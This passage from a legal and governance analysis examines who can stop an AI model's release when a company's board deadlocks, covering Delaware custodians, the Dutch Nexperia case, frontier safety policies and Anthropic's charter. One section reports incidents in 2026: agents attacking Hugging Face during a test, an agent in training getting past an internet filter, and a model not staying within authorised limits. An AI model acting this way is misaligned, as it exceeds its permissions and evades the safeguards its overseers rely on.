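The injury must also come from the deadlock, so it matters what happens by default when a vote is tied. If a tied vote keeps a model off the market, the obvious injury is commercial, such as lost sales and customers lost to competitors, so the directors who favour release would have the more natural case for a custodian. If a tied vote lets the release go ahead, the directors who want to stop it could blame the deadlock for the danger, but they would still have to show that the danger threatened the business.

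A shareholder in a public benefit corporation could argue that the corporation's business includes the public benefit named in its charter, so a threat to that benefit injures the business. This argument has some support, because the directors must take the public benefit into account. But none of the four cases tested it, and a judge might answer that lawmakers gave outsiders no way to enforce the public benefit provisions and did not mean section 226 to provide one.

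A failed election would be a simpler ground for appointing a custodian, because the applicant need not prove any injury. TransPerfect's founders formally agreed that they could not elect new directors, and the Delaware Supreme Court noted that this alone allowed the judge to appoint one. But shareholders at most AI companies will probably manage to elect someone.

### How long the courts take

| Company | Starting point | What the court did | Time taken |
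|---|---|---|---|
| Emtrol | Failed election, 8 April 1981 | Ordered the appointment of a custodian, 30 July 1982 | Nearly 16 months |
| TransPerfect | Application, 23 May 2014 | Decided that a custodian should sell the company, 13 August 2015 | Nearly 15 months |
| Applied Cleantech | Lawsuit, 2 September 2016 | Decided to appoint a custodian with a vote, 13 February 2017 | Just over 5 months |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | Disputed press release, 1 February 2022 | Ordered the company to stay neutral, 15 February 2022 | 2 weeks |

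Applied Cleantech's shareholders did not ask the court to hurry until November 2016. The court still took about three months to decide, and the parties then had ten days to suggest names for the custodian. An applicant can ask for an interim custodian before the trial, but the court may refuse. *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company* (2014) reports that the court refused such a request at TransPerfect on 3 December 2014, although both the board and the shareholders were deadlocked. Elting had applied more than six months earlier.

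The Aerojet order shows that the Delaware Court of Chancery can act within weeks when it has to. But that order was relatively easy to frame, because the court could tell the company to stay neutral in an election without choosing either side's candidates. A dispute over whether to release a model has no neutral option, so a temporary order would give one faction what it wanted until the trial. A judge might prefer to keep an unreleased model unreleased, since a pause is easier to reverse than a release, but the four cases offer no direct precedent for this.

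While the case goes on, the chief executive continues to run the company. In the summer of 2016, while Aharon was putting off a board meeting, he accused Applied Cleantech's Canadian partner of breaking its contract and ended the company's agreements with a Mexican distributor, both without the board's approval. The judge later said these matters were the board's job. At Aerojet, according to Hunton's *Board Deadlock Requires Corporate Neutrality in Proxy Contest*, the court held that the chief executive's authority as an officer did not extend to company press releases about the rival candidates.

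Directors could cite both decisions against a chief executive who released a model while the board was split. But both rulings came months after the events, and by then a model could be in wide use. The rulings would also help directors less if the company's rules already let the chief executive decide on releases. The Aerojet dispute was over control of the board, which is further from a chief executive's ordinary work than launching a product.

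### What a custodian would know, and who could hold them to account

The Supreme Court wanted a custodian with business experience for Emtrol, which made sense for a company whose owners were arguing about pay, dividends and control of its funds. Someone with that background might struggle to judge whether a model could help a user build a weapon. In *Kleinberg*, the judge asked the parties to propose at least three candidates and describe their qualifications, so the shareholders of an AI company could suggest people who understood the technology. Emtrol's custodian could not be a shareholder or creditor of the company or its affiliates. It might be hard to find an AI specialist whom both sides considered impartial, because many have worked for a developer or one of its competitors.

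A custodian could hire experts, but the earlier calculations suggest that an outsider may add little without new tests. The powers listed in *Kleinberg* mostly concern running meetings, so an AI company's shareholders would do well to ask for an order that also gives the custodian access to the model and its test results, and a budget for further testing.

Custodians answer mainly to the judge. Emtrol's custodians would serve for as long as the Court of Chancery thought necessary, or until every shareholder asked for their discharge, so neither side could dismiss them on its own. Emtrol would pay them, and the court would approve the amount. Applied Cleantech was probably insolvent, so the judge asked the parties for a plan to cover the custodian's fees and expenses.

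These arrangements protect custodians from the factions, but they do not prevent lawsuits. The Delaware Court of Chancery recounts that after the order to sell TransPerfect, Shawe began an "aggressive campaign" of litigation against Elting, her husband, her advisers and the custodian, among others. In *Kleinberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster planned to include terms on exculpation, indemnification and advancement in the order appointing the custodian. Such terms can limit a custodian's personal liability and require the company to cover their losses and pay their legal costs as they arise. Few people would take the job without some such protection. But depending on the wording, a custodian who voted for a harmful release might bear little of the financial cost.

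Judges may also review a custodian's decisions only lightly. The order to sell TransPerfect allowed the court to overturn the custodian's choices, including the choice of buyer, only for an abuse of discretion. In *Elting v. Shawe*, decided on 3 May 2018, the Delaware Supreme Court agreed that the custodian had not abused his discretion, nearly four years after Elting first applied. A judge who used the same standard for a custodian's vote to release an AI model could uphold the vote as reasonable without deciding whether the model was safe.

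## Dutch court records: interim directors and shares held by a trustee

A Delaware judge usually appoints a custodian only after someone proves a deadlock, which can take months. The Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes inside Dutch companies, applies a looser test and has acted within hours. In October 2025 it suspended the chief executive of the chipmaker Nexperia and gave an outsider a decisive vote on the board. It also transferred almost all the owner's shares to an administrator, a trustee who votes them in the owner's place.

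The dispute was over the management and control of a company that makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It had nothing to do with AI safety. It matters here because the court took charge of both the board and the shareholder vote, and because part of the company then stopped following orders from head office.

### How the inquiry procedure works

A case begins with a request for an investigation into how a company is run. Under the Dutch Civil Code, the request can come from the company itself, trade unions with members there, or shareholders with a large enough stake. An advocate general, a public prosecutor attached to the appeal courts, can also make the request in the public interest. Delaware's section 226 gives no public official that power. A Dutch advocate general could in principle request an investigation into an AI company's release even if none of its shareholders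 were worried about it.

The court orders an investigation if it finds well-founded reasons to doubt that the company's policy or conduct is sound. Article 2:8 of the Civil Code requires the people involved in a company to treat one another reasonably and fairly, and the law firm CMS explains that a breach of this article can supply such reasons. A breach does not automatically amount to mismanagement. The court decides whether there was mismanagement only if someone asks it to, after reading the investigators' report.

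In the meantime, the Enterprise Chamber can impose immediate measures if the company, its business or the investigation needs them, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. For example, the chamber can suspend a director or temporarily transfer shares to an administrator.

The test does not require a tied vote. A board split evenly over releasing a model could meet it if the split was damaging the company, but so could a board on which the chief executive always got his way, which is closer to what happened at Nexperia.

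### The measures of October 2025

Nexperia grew out of the semiconductor division of Philips and is headquartered in Nijmegen. Wingtech, a Chinese company listed in Shanghai, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than CNY 30 billion, or about $4.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

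On 1 October 2025 some of Zhang's fellow directors petitioned the Enterprise Chamber on Nexperia's behalf to suspend him, appoint an independent director and place Wingtech's shares in trust. The court agreed within hours, without hearing Zhang or Wingtech. It had never granted immediate measures in this way, as the Dutch lawyer Hennis explains in *Nexperia* (2025).

A hearing followed within days. On 7 October the court provisionally found valid reasons to doubt sound management under Zhang, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* lists further rulings on 8 and 13 October and reports that, under the resulting arrangement, Zhang remained suspended, a temporary non-executive director held decisive voting rights, and an administrator held every share but one.

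The court was first concerned about a conflict of interest. According to Hennis, it believed that Zhang had told Nexperia to order €200 million of products from a Chinese company he controlled. Nexperia neither needed nor could use the products, and the court thought Zhang was trying to cover the other company's losses. The court was also concerned about how he governed Nexperia. The company had promised the Dutch state a supervisory board with real powers but had not set one up. Zhang had also transferred authority over the company's bank accounts from three European directors to associates with no financial experience, according to EW Magazine's *Rechter wil onderzoek naar Nexperia, oplossing conflict ver weg* (2026).

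The decisive vote would have had little effect if Wingtech could have called a shareholders' meeting and dismissed the director who held it. Placing the shares under an administrator prevented this by removing the majority held by Yuching, Wingtech's holding company. The court left Yuching one share so that it could still attend shareholders' meetings and receive shareholder information.

### A government order at the same time

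A day before the directors went to court, the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. According to the law firm BUREN, his order allowed him, for up to a year, to block decisions by Nexperia that might harm its production capacity, knowledge or future as a European company. The minister kept the order secret until news of it leaked on 12 October.

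The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) denies that the government had any part in suspending Zhang or placing the shares under management. CMS adds that the other directors had considered going to court before the minister acted. The Court of Appeal also says that the minister's order played no role in its later decision to investigate.

The minister's order and the court's intervention were legally separate, but the order helped create the emergency that justified the court's speed. According to Hennis, the court said it had not waited to hear Zhang because new American export restrictions and the minister's order endangered Nexperia's operations. Wingtech appealed on 26 November, arguing that the state's role had made the procedure unfair, Just Auto reports.

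### Export controls and a divided company

China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese affiliates and subcontractors, which assembled and tested many of the company's chips. Honda had to stop making some cars, and Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. China lifted the ban after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in late October. The Dutch minister suspended his order in November as a gesture of goodwill, but the court's measures stayed in place.

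By then Nexperia had split in two. Its European factories make wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits, and its Chinese arm packages and distributes the chips. The Chinese arm complained that head office had stopped sending it wafers, and head office replied that the Chinese arm was ignoring its instructions.

It is hard to say how much of this the court caused. CMS treats the export ban as retaliation for the minister's order, and the ban did most of the early damage to carmakers. But the court dates the rift inside Nexperia to after its own measures. In the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer), the Volt party asked whether the minister had properly anticipated China's reaction. The judge, who had only a few hours to decide, was even less able to anticipate it.

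### The inquiry and the position in November 2026

At a hearing in January 2026, lawyers for Zhang and Wingtech presented Zhang as a successful businessman steering Nexperia through geopolitical trouble, and asked the court not to investigate. In February the court ordered an inquiry by two investigators and kept all the measures in place. The judges found that a conflict of interest had been handled without due care. They also saw signs that Zhang, under the threat of sanctions, had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues.

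The interim director, Guido Dierick, a former manager at the chipmaker NXP, had a decisive vote but could not get Wingtech to negotiate. He told the Dutch broadcaster BNR that he had emailed Wingtech several times to propose a meeting on neutral ground and that Wingtech had put him off. In October 2026 Nexperia was still asking for financial information about its Chinese subsidiaries and said it had received no substantive response, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

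Both sides also went to court elsewhere. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its management in Dongguan, China, demanding CNY 8 billion and the return of control. The court froze about CNY 2.1 billion of assets in August. In November Nexperia claimed $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies, accusing them of building a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the allegations.

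On 11 November 2026, to enforce its earlier orders, the Enterprise Chamber told Wingtech, Zhang and others to stop interfering with Nexperia's business and to respect the powers of the court's appointees, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). The court also gave Wingtech seven days to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. In one, Wingtech had asked for an end to the Dutch inquiry, and in the other, for all of Nexperia's shares, free of charge, if the inquiry continued. These details come from Wingtech's filings, as summarised in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Most breaches carry a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total.

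Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Meanwhile, the appointees may ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech claims the appointees had already proposed leaving Wingtech with the Chinese companies and only a minority share of the rest. The appointees deny that they are preparing to sell a majority stake or divide the company.

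### What an AI company could take from the case

If the directors of a Dutch AI company believed their chief executive was about to release a dangerous model against the board's wishes, they could, on the Nexperia precedent, petition in the morning and might have an order by evening. Hennis writes that the court wanted to "freeze" the situation until it could hold a proper hearing, because Nexperia might otherwise lose crucial knowledge. The same reasoning would support delaying the model's release for a few days.

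The directors would still have to show that the company's interests required it. In the Nexperia rulings, the survival of the business was at risk and the evidence of self-dealing was strong. It would be harder to suspend a chief executive who sincerely thought the model was safe and had no conflict of interest. But Hennis says the court is especially willing to intervene when wider interests of society are at stake, so danger to the public may carry more weight in Amsterdam than it has in Delaware.

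Enforcement abroad is a bigger difficulty. Dierick had clear authority under Dutch law, and managers in China ignored it for more than a year. Head office had some leverage, because the Chinese factory needed its wafers. But a foreign subsidiary that already held a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, could keep running the model for as long as it had computers. To withdraw a model worldwide, a court-appointed director would need control of the servers and access credentials as well as a vote. Fines might not help much either. A €300 million penalty is a serious threat to Wingtech, but would be a minor expense for an AI company worth more than a trillion dollars.

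### Who holds the court and its appointees to account

The first order took away an owner's votes before the owner knew about the case. Hennis suggests that this could conflict with the right to a fair hearing and the protection of property under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court justified the order by saying it would last only until a hearing a few days later, which it held. But by mid-November 2026 the measures had lasted more than thirteen months, without any finding of mismanagement that would make them permanent.

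The measures have no fixed end date and continue until a party persuades the court that the company no longer needs them or that they need changing. The court said in February that an inquiry often takes more than six months, and the public has no general right to read the report. The court stresses that Yuching still owns the shares. That may not reassure Wingtech much, since it lost CNY 623 million in the first nine months of 2026 after a profit of CNY 1.5 billion a year earlier. Yicai Global links the loss to the dispute.

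Wingtech can appeal only to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews points of law and does not rehear the facts. The measures can stay in force during the appeal. Wolters Kluwer, a legal publisher, discusses another possible route, a claim against the Dutch state under an investment treaty. Such a claim might bring compensation years later, but it would not help anyone reverse a release decision.

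As with Delaware custodians, the company ordinarily pays the Enterprise Chamber's appointees, and neither side can dismiss them. In principle, appointees face the same claims as other directors. They also risk being sued in a country whose courts do not accept their appointment, as the Dongguan case illustrates.

### England, and which AI companies either system could reach

English law has no close equivalent to this combination of measures. Under the Companies Act 2006, a shareholder can petition the court on the ground that those running the company have unfairly prejudiced shareholders' interests. The judge can make any order he or she thinks fit, but usually orders one side to buy the other's shares, which leaves the disputed decision to whoever remains. A judge can also order a shareholders' meeting if it is impracticable to hold one in the normal way, and can let a single shareholder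 count as a quorum. This prevents a minority from blocking a meeting by staying away, but it does not help two equal owners who disagree, because English judges have refused to use the power to hand control to one of them.

The place of incorporation largely determines which system applies. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are Delaware corporations, so neither court could rearrange their boards in this way. Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Google DeepMind both have English companies. But Google's parent, Alphabet, owns all of DeepMind, so there is no minority shareholder to bring a petition. In the Netherlands the most obvious candidate is Nebius Group, which rents out computing power for AI and supplies model developers more than it competes with them. A Dutch subsidiary of an American developer could also face an inquiry, as Nexperia did under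 a Chinese parent. The court could then replace the people who ran the subsidiary, but the American parent would normally still decide whether to release a model.

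## Company safety policies: who decides, and what happens if no one does

AI developers' safety policies set out how they test models for catastrophic risks, how they respond to those risks, and who approves a new model. Most of these policies leave approval to executives, and developers rarely leave it to a vote of the board. A majority of the directors could still overrule the executives, but an evenly split board usually could not.

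### Anthropic's current rule

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses how dangerous Anthropic's models are and explains whether their benefits justify the risks. Internal experts draft it, and other employees look for weaknesses. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it. They promptly share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

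The officer is Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between him and Amodei. Since it calls for both to approve, either can presumably hold a model back by refusing. But nothing in the policy stops the chief executive from replacing the officer. The officer also interprets the policy, so if directors thought the two executives had misread it, he would be the first to judge whether they had.

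### Why a tied board stops nothing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier version of this rule. Under that version, the chief executive and the officer decided whether to deploy a model and told the board and the trust their decision before going ahead.

Suppose that under the earlier rule the two executives approve a release on Monday, tell the board on Tuesday and plan to launch on Friday. Three of six directors object. Since the release does not need the board's approval, they would have to pass a motion to stop it. They are one vote short, so the model ships on Friday. It would also ship if too few directors turned up for a quorum.

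The earlier rule at least gives objectors a few days' warning, which they could use to win over a fourth director or persuade one of the executives to reconsider. Under version 3.4, the executives inform the board and the trust only after approving the report, and they can act on it without waiting for a reply. The policy's changelog mentions no change to this step after version 3.0 (February 2026), so the warning was probably dropped in that version.

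The timetable weakens the board further. A Risk Report covers the models in public use on a date up to 30 days before publication, so the public can be using a model before the directors receive the report that covers it. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require the board or the trust to see that analysis first.

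### When the board and the trust must approve

The default outcome is reversed in one situation. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, but that its own models add little to it because competitors' models are just as dangerous. The policy calls this a marginal risk analysis. If this analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Anthropic therefore may not go ahead if the board cannot reach a majority.

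This protection is narrower than it looks. The chief executive could approve the report as an executive and then use his casting vote to break a board tie in its favour, though the trust would still have to agree. Someone must also decide whether the marginal argument played a major role. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the trigger as a decision "partly based" on such an argument, but under version 3.4 of the policy, partial reliance only requires Anthropic to publish more of its reasoning. An executive who wanted to avoid a vote could describe the argument as secondary. Because the board and the trust approve a report rather than a model, it is also unclear whether a refusal would require Anthropic to withdraw a model already in use.

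According to Anthropic's (2026) list of revisions, since April the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, but it does not have to suspend a release while they work.

The board must also approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the trust. The chief executive and the officer propose them. If the directors split and nobody breaks the tie, the existing policy stays in force. That would prevent the policy from being weakened, but it would also stop a cautious half of the board from requiring the board's consent for releases.

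Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, suggest such a rule for models above a certain capability level, and think it would burden Anthropic relatively little. A tied vote would then keep the model off the market, unless the chief executive used the casting vote. Directors in either faction could also withhold consent to win concessions on other matters.

### Rules that work without a vote

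A company can avoid the problem of a split board by deciding in advance when it will stop. Anthropic's policies before version 3.0 came close to this by committing the company to pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability and the required safeguards were not ready. In principle the pause needed no vote, so a deadlocked board could not have prevented it.

In practice, someone still had to declare that a model had reached the level. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged such declarations because they could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. An escape clause also let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without similar ones. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, arguing that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Williams and Freund disliked the change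 at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

Version 3.4 retains two conditional promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic will delay such a model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe. The first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Neither promise specifies who judges whether its condition holds.

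Events in November 2026 showed how difficult it is to judge such thresholds. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review of the August report agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic amended its prospectus to say it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this determination on what it expected from future models, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but it was uncertain.

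Once the threshold is met, version 3.4 requires an outside review if Anthropic has removed important information from the public report. The two promises to delay also take effect if their other conditions hold. Meeting the threshold does not give the board a vote on the next release.

### How other companies divide the decision

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive or his delegate decides. The board can reverse a decision, but the decision stands if the directors cannot agree to reverse it.

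Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 has a clearer approval step. Once a model reaches a "critical capability level", Google can make it generally available only after an internal governance body accepts the case that it is safe. Meta's framework of the same month lets a leadership team approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. At both companies, a model therefore has to wait if managers make no decision, but a split among the parent company's directors would not delay it. xAI's framework of August 2025 makes named employees responsible for particular risks but does not specify who approves a release.

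Companies often revise their safety policies, so the table gives the date of each one. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its rules.

| Policy | Who proposes | Who decides | Who is only told | Must the board approve? | Default outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026, ordinary case | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust | No | The executives' decision stands |
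| Anthropic, July 2026, if marginal risk plays a major role | Internal experts | Chief executive, officer, board and trust | Nobody in this group | Yes, and so must the trust | No approval, so Anthropic may not go ahead |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | Safety and Security Committee, though the board can reverse the decision | No | The chief executive's decision stands |
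| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Internal teams | Internal governance body | Not specified | No | A model at a critical level waits |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams | Leadership team | Not specified | No | The model waits for the leadership team |
| xAI, August 2025 | Employees responsible for each risk | Not specified | Not specified | No | Not specified |

### How an outside study scores these arrangements

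Stelling and colleagues compared the published frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored each company on each criterion as a percentage, with quotations and reasons. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process.

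Overall scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. The median governance score was 20 percent, but a company that matched the best score any competitor achieved on each governance criterion would have reached 75 percent, the widest gap of the four areas. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may still need to be developed.

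They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Anthropic scored 75 percent on having a dedicated executive risk officer, while the median score was zero.

These scores are a poor guide to what would happen in a deadlock. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do, and the scoring required subjective judgment. A company can also earn credit for a risk officer who makes it easier for management to decide without the board. Anthropic's officer is one of the two people who approve a release, so the post adds a second opinion among the executives but does not help a divided board act.

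The law does little to enforce these promises. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own published framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. Anthropic therefore might not be fined for failing to inform its board as the Responsible Scaling Policy requires.

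### Who stopped work in 2026

Both companies halted work on advanced models several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got past an internet filter, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

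Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that it would give the company time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

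The companies announced these stops as their own decisions, and no board vote on any of them is publicly known. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces a passage on pretraining from an essay by Amodei, who writes that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard, without naming a person or a body. Elsewhere in that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes AI can be built safely and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The "we" could mean the executives, the board or both. Directors may well have discussed the pauses in private, but Anthropic's policy did not ordinarily require their consent.

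The pauses therefore show that management can stop work when it wants to, but not that a divided board could have ordered a stop. If Amodei and McCandlish had wanted to start pretraining in November and the directors had split three to three on whether to wait, the executives could have gone ahead under version 3.4, and Amodei's casting vote could have defeated a motion to delay. A split board also could not have ended a pause that the executives wanted to continue.

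Management also decides when a pause ends. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining date or can check when the security work is finished. It accepts that the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also notes that the company kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. A pause that has little effect on current sales is weak evidence of what executives would do if stopping meant withdrawing a profitable model.

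Anthropic has also introduced an automatic 14-day delay between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Directors could examine the model during the delay, which takes effect without a majority vote. But Anthropic can still use the model for safety research during that time, and it decides which research counts as safety research.

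## Anthropic's charter: how a tied board vote is decided

If Anthropic's directors split evenly on a decision, the chief executive has the deciding vote. Under the March 2025 version of the company's certificate of incorporation, each director normally has one vote. If a vote is tied and the chief executive is also a director, he gets an additional "Deadlock Vote", unless he "is not disinterested or has a conflict of interest". The rule seems to have been added after September 2023, when Anthropic filed an earlier version of the certificate.

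Section 141(d) of Delaware's corporation law lets a charter give directors unequal votes. If a charter does so, any rule that calls for a majority of the directors means a majority of the votes they hold. Anthropic's charter repeats this majority rule. If a board of six splits three to three, it therefore casts seven votes, and the chief executive's side wins four to three.

The extra vote belongs to the office of chief executive. An interim chief executive who was already a director would have it, but one hired from outside would first need a seat on the board. Nobody would have it while the post was empty, so if the board dismissed its chief executive and then split evenly over a successor, no casting vote could break the tie.

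### How one empty seat produces a tie

The board had seven seats when loops described it on 7 October 2026. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Holders of preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually buy, had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Long-Term Benefit Trust was entitled to choose the other four directors, but only three of those four were in office.

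One of the three is Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, whom the trust appointed in May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Another is Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis. The third, Chris Liddell, is a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors who served in the first Trump administration, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reports. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had chosen Liddell, and loops infers by elimination that the trust did. Jay Kreps had resigned from the fourth seat in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest.

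If the trust's three directors vote against the other three, the vote is tied and Amodei decides. If the trust fills the empty seat and the new director sides with its existing three, they win four to three. NDTV Profit describes the trust's power as covering a majority of the board's authorised seats, which is not always a majority of the directors in office. The trust could have filled the vacancy, which for more than four months left its directors without a majority and gave the deciding vote to the executive they are supposed to supervise.

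A full board can also tie if one director is absent or withdraws. Narasimhan, for example, might have to sit out a vote on a contract with Novartis. The result is less certain if a director attends but abstains. The seven directors present would hold eight votes, including the extra one, and the side that received the extra vote would have only four, which is not a majority. Under a literal reading of the charter, the motion would fail, though a judge might hold that a vote created to decide a tie must be enough to decide it.

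Directors may not vote according to who chose them. The trust's three directors made their careers running large companies or managing those companies' finances, and they could easily side with Amodei on a release or disagree with one another. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the trust itself looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

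According to the prospectus, Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on its nominating and corporate governance committee. Nasdaq normally expects that committee to be independent, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls a majority of the board. Financial Express reports that most directors, and all members of the audit and compensation committees, are independent of management. Hastings is the lead independent director, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Neither report mentions a successor to Kreps.

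The listing may have made the directors whom the trust does not choose a more uniform group. Under the prospectus, the co-founders' special share lets them outvote all other shareholders in electing those directors. If Razavi's seat is now one of those, the co-founders can decide who holds all three seats.

### When the extra vote changes the result

A tied motion fails without the extra vote, so that vote changes the result only when the chief executive supports the motion. The table assumes a board of six, split three to three.

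| Motion | Chief executive's position | Result without the extra vote | Result under the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a Risk Report that needs the board's consent | For | Not approved | The board approves, but the trust must also agree |
| Delay a product | For | No delay | Delay |
| Delay a product | Against | No delay | No delay |
| Remove the chief executive | Against | He stays | He stays |

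The extra vote makes the most difference in the first row. The second row matters less than it seems to, because a chief executive who wants to delay a product can usually do so without asking the board.

### Two tests of the conflict exception

Suppose the trust's three directors propose to remove Amodei and the other three directors oppose them. Amodei plainly has a personal interest, so the exception bars him from using his extra vote, though he keeps his ordinary one. He doesn't need the extra vote, because three votes out of six are not a majority, so the proposal fails.

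If he withdrew, as lawyers would probably advise, the motion would pass by three to two. It would also pass if only his sister withdrew. The conflict exception does not mention her, but Delaware courts treat close family ties as a reason to doubt a director's independence. If all three opponents stayed away, however, only three of the board's seven members would be present, one short of the default quorum, and the board could not remove anyone.

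The trustees cannot dismiss a chief executive themselves, as an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged in late 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. But a board ordinarily can by majority vote. With the fourth seat filled, the trust's directors could remove Amodei by four votes to three, unless another agreement requires a larger majority.

A motion to delay a product that earns much of Anthropic's revenue is a harder test. Amodei owns about 2 percent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. That stake is worth about $30 billion at the valuation reported before the listing. If the delay reduced the company's value by 5 percent, he would lose $1.5 billion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged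 80 percent of their equity to charity, which would cut his own loss to about $300 million.

Even so, Amodei would probably keep the extra vote. Delaware judges generally look for a financial interest that other shareholders do not share, and here every shareholder would lose in proportion to their holdings. Under the state's law on public benefit corporations, owning shares also does not by itself give a director a conflict when weighing profit against the public benefit, unless it would create one in an ordinary corporation. Amodei would be more likely to have a conflict if, for example, he had a bonus tied to the launch date or a private stake in a major customer.

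The charter therefore lets a chief executive with billions of dollars at stake break a tie over the product that earns the money. It does not specify who decides whether he has a conflict of interest. If the directors split on that question too, the Court of Chancery might have to decide it, possibly after the product has been released.

### The 61 percent rule

The March 2025 charter also limited what an ordinary majority could do. For matters listed in a separate investors' rights agreement, the board could need the approval of either the director elected by preferred shareholders or at least 61 percent of the directors in office. At each of the board's recent sizes, the trust's directors would have been one vote short of that threshold.

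| Directors in office | Chosen by the trust | Trust's share | Directors needed for 61 percent |
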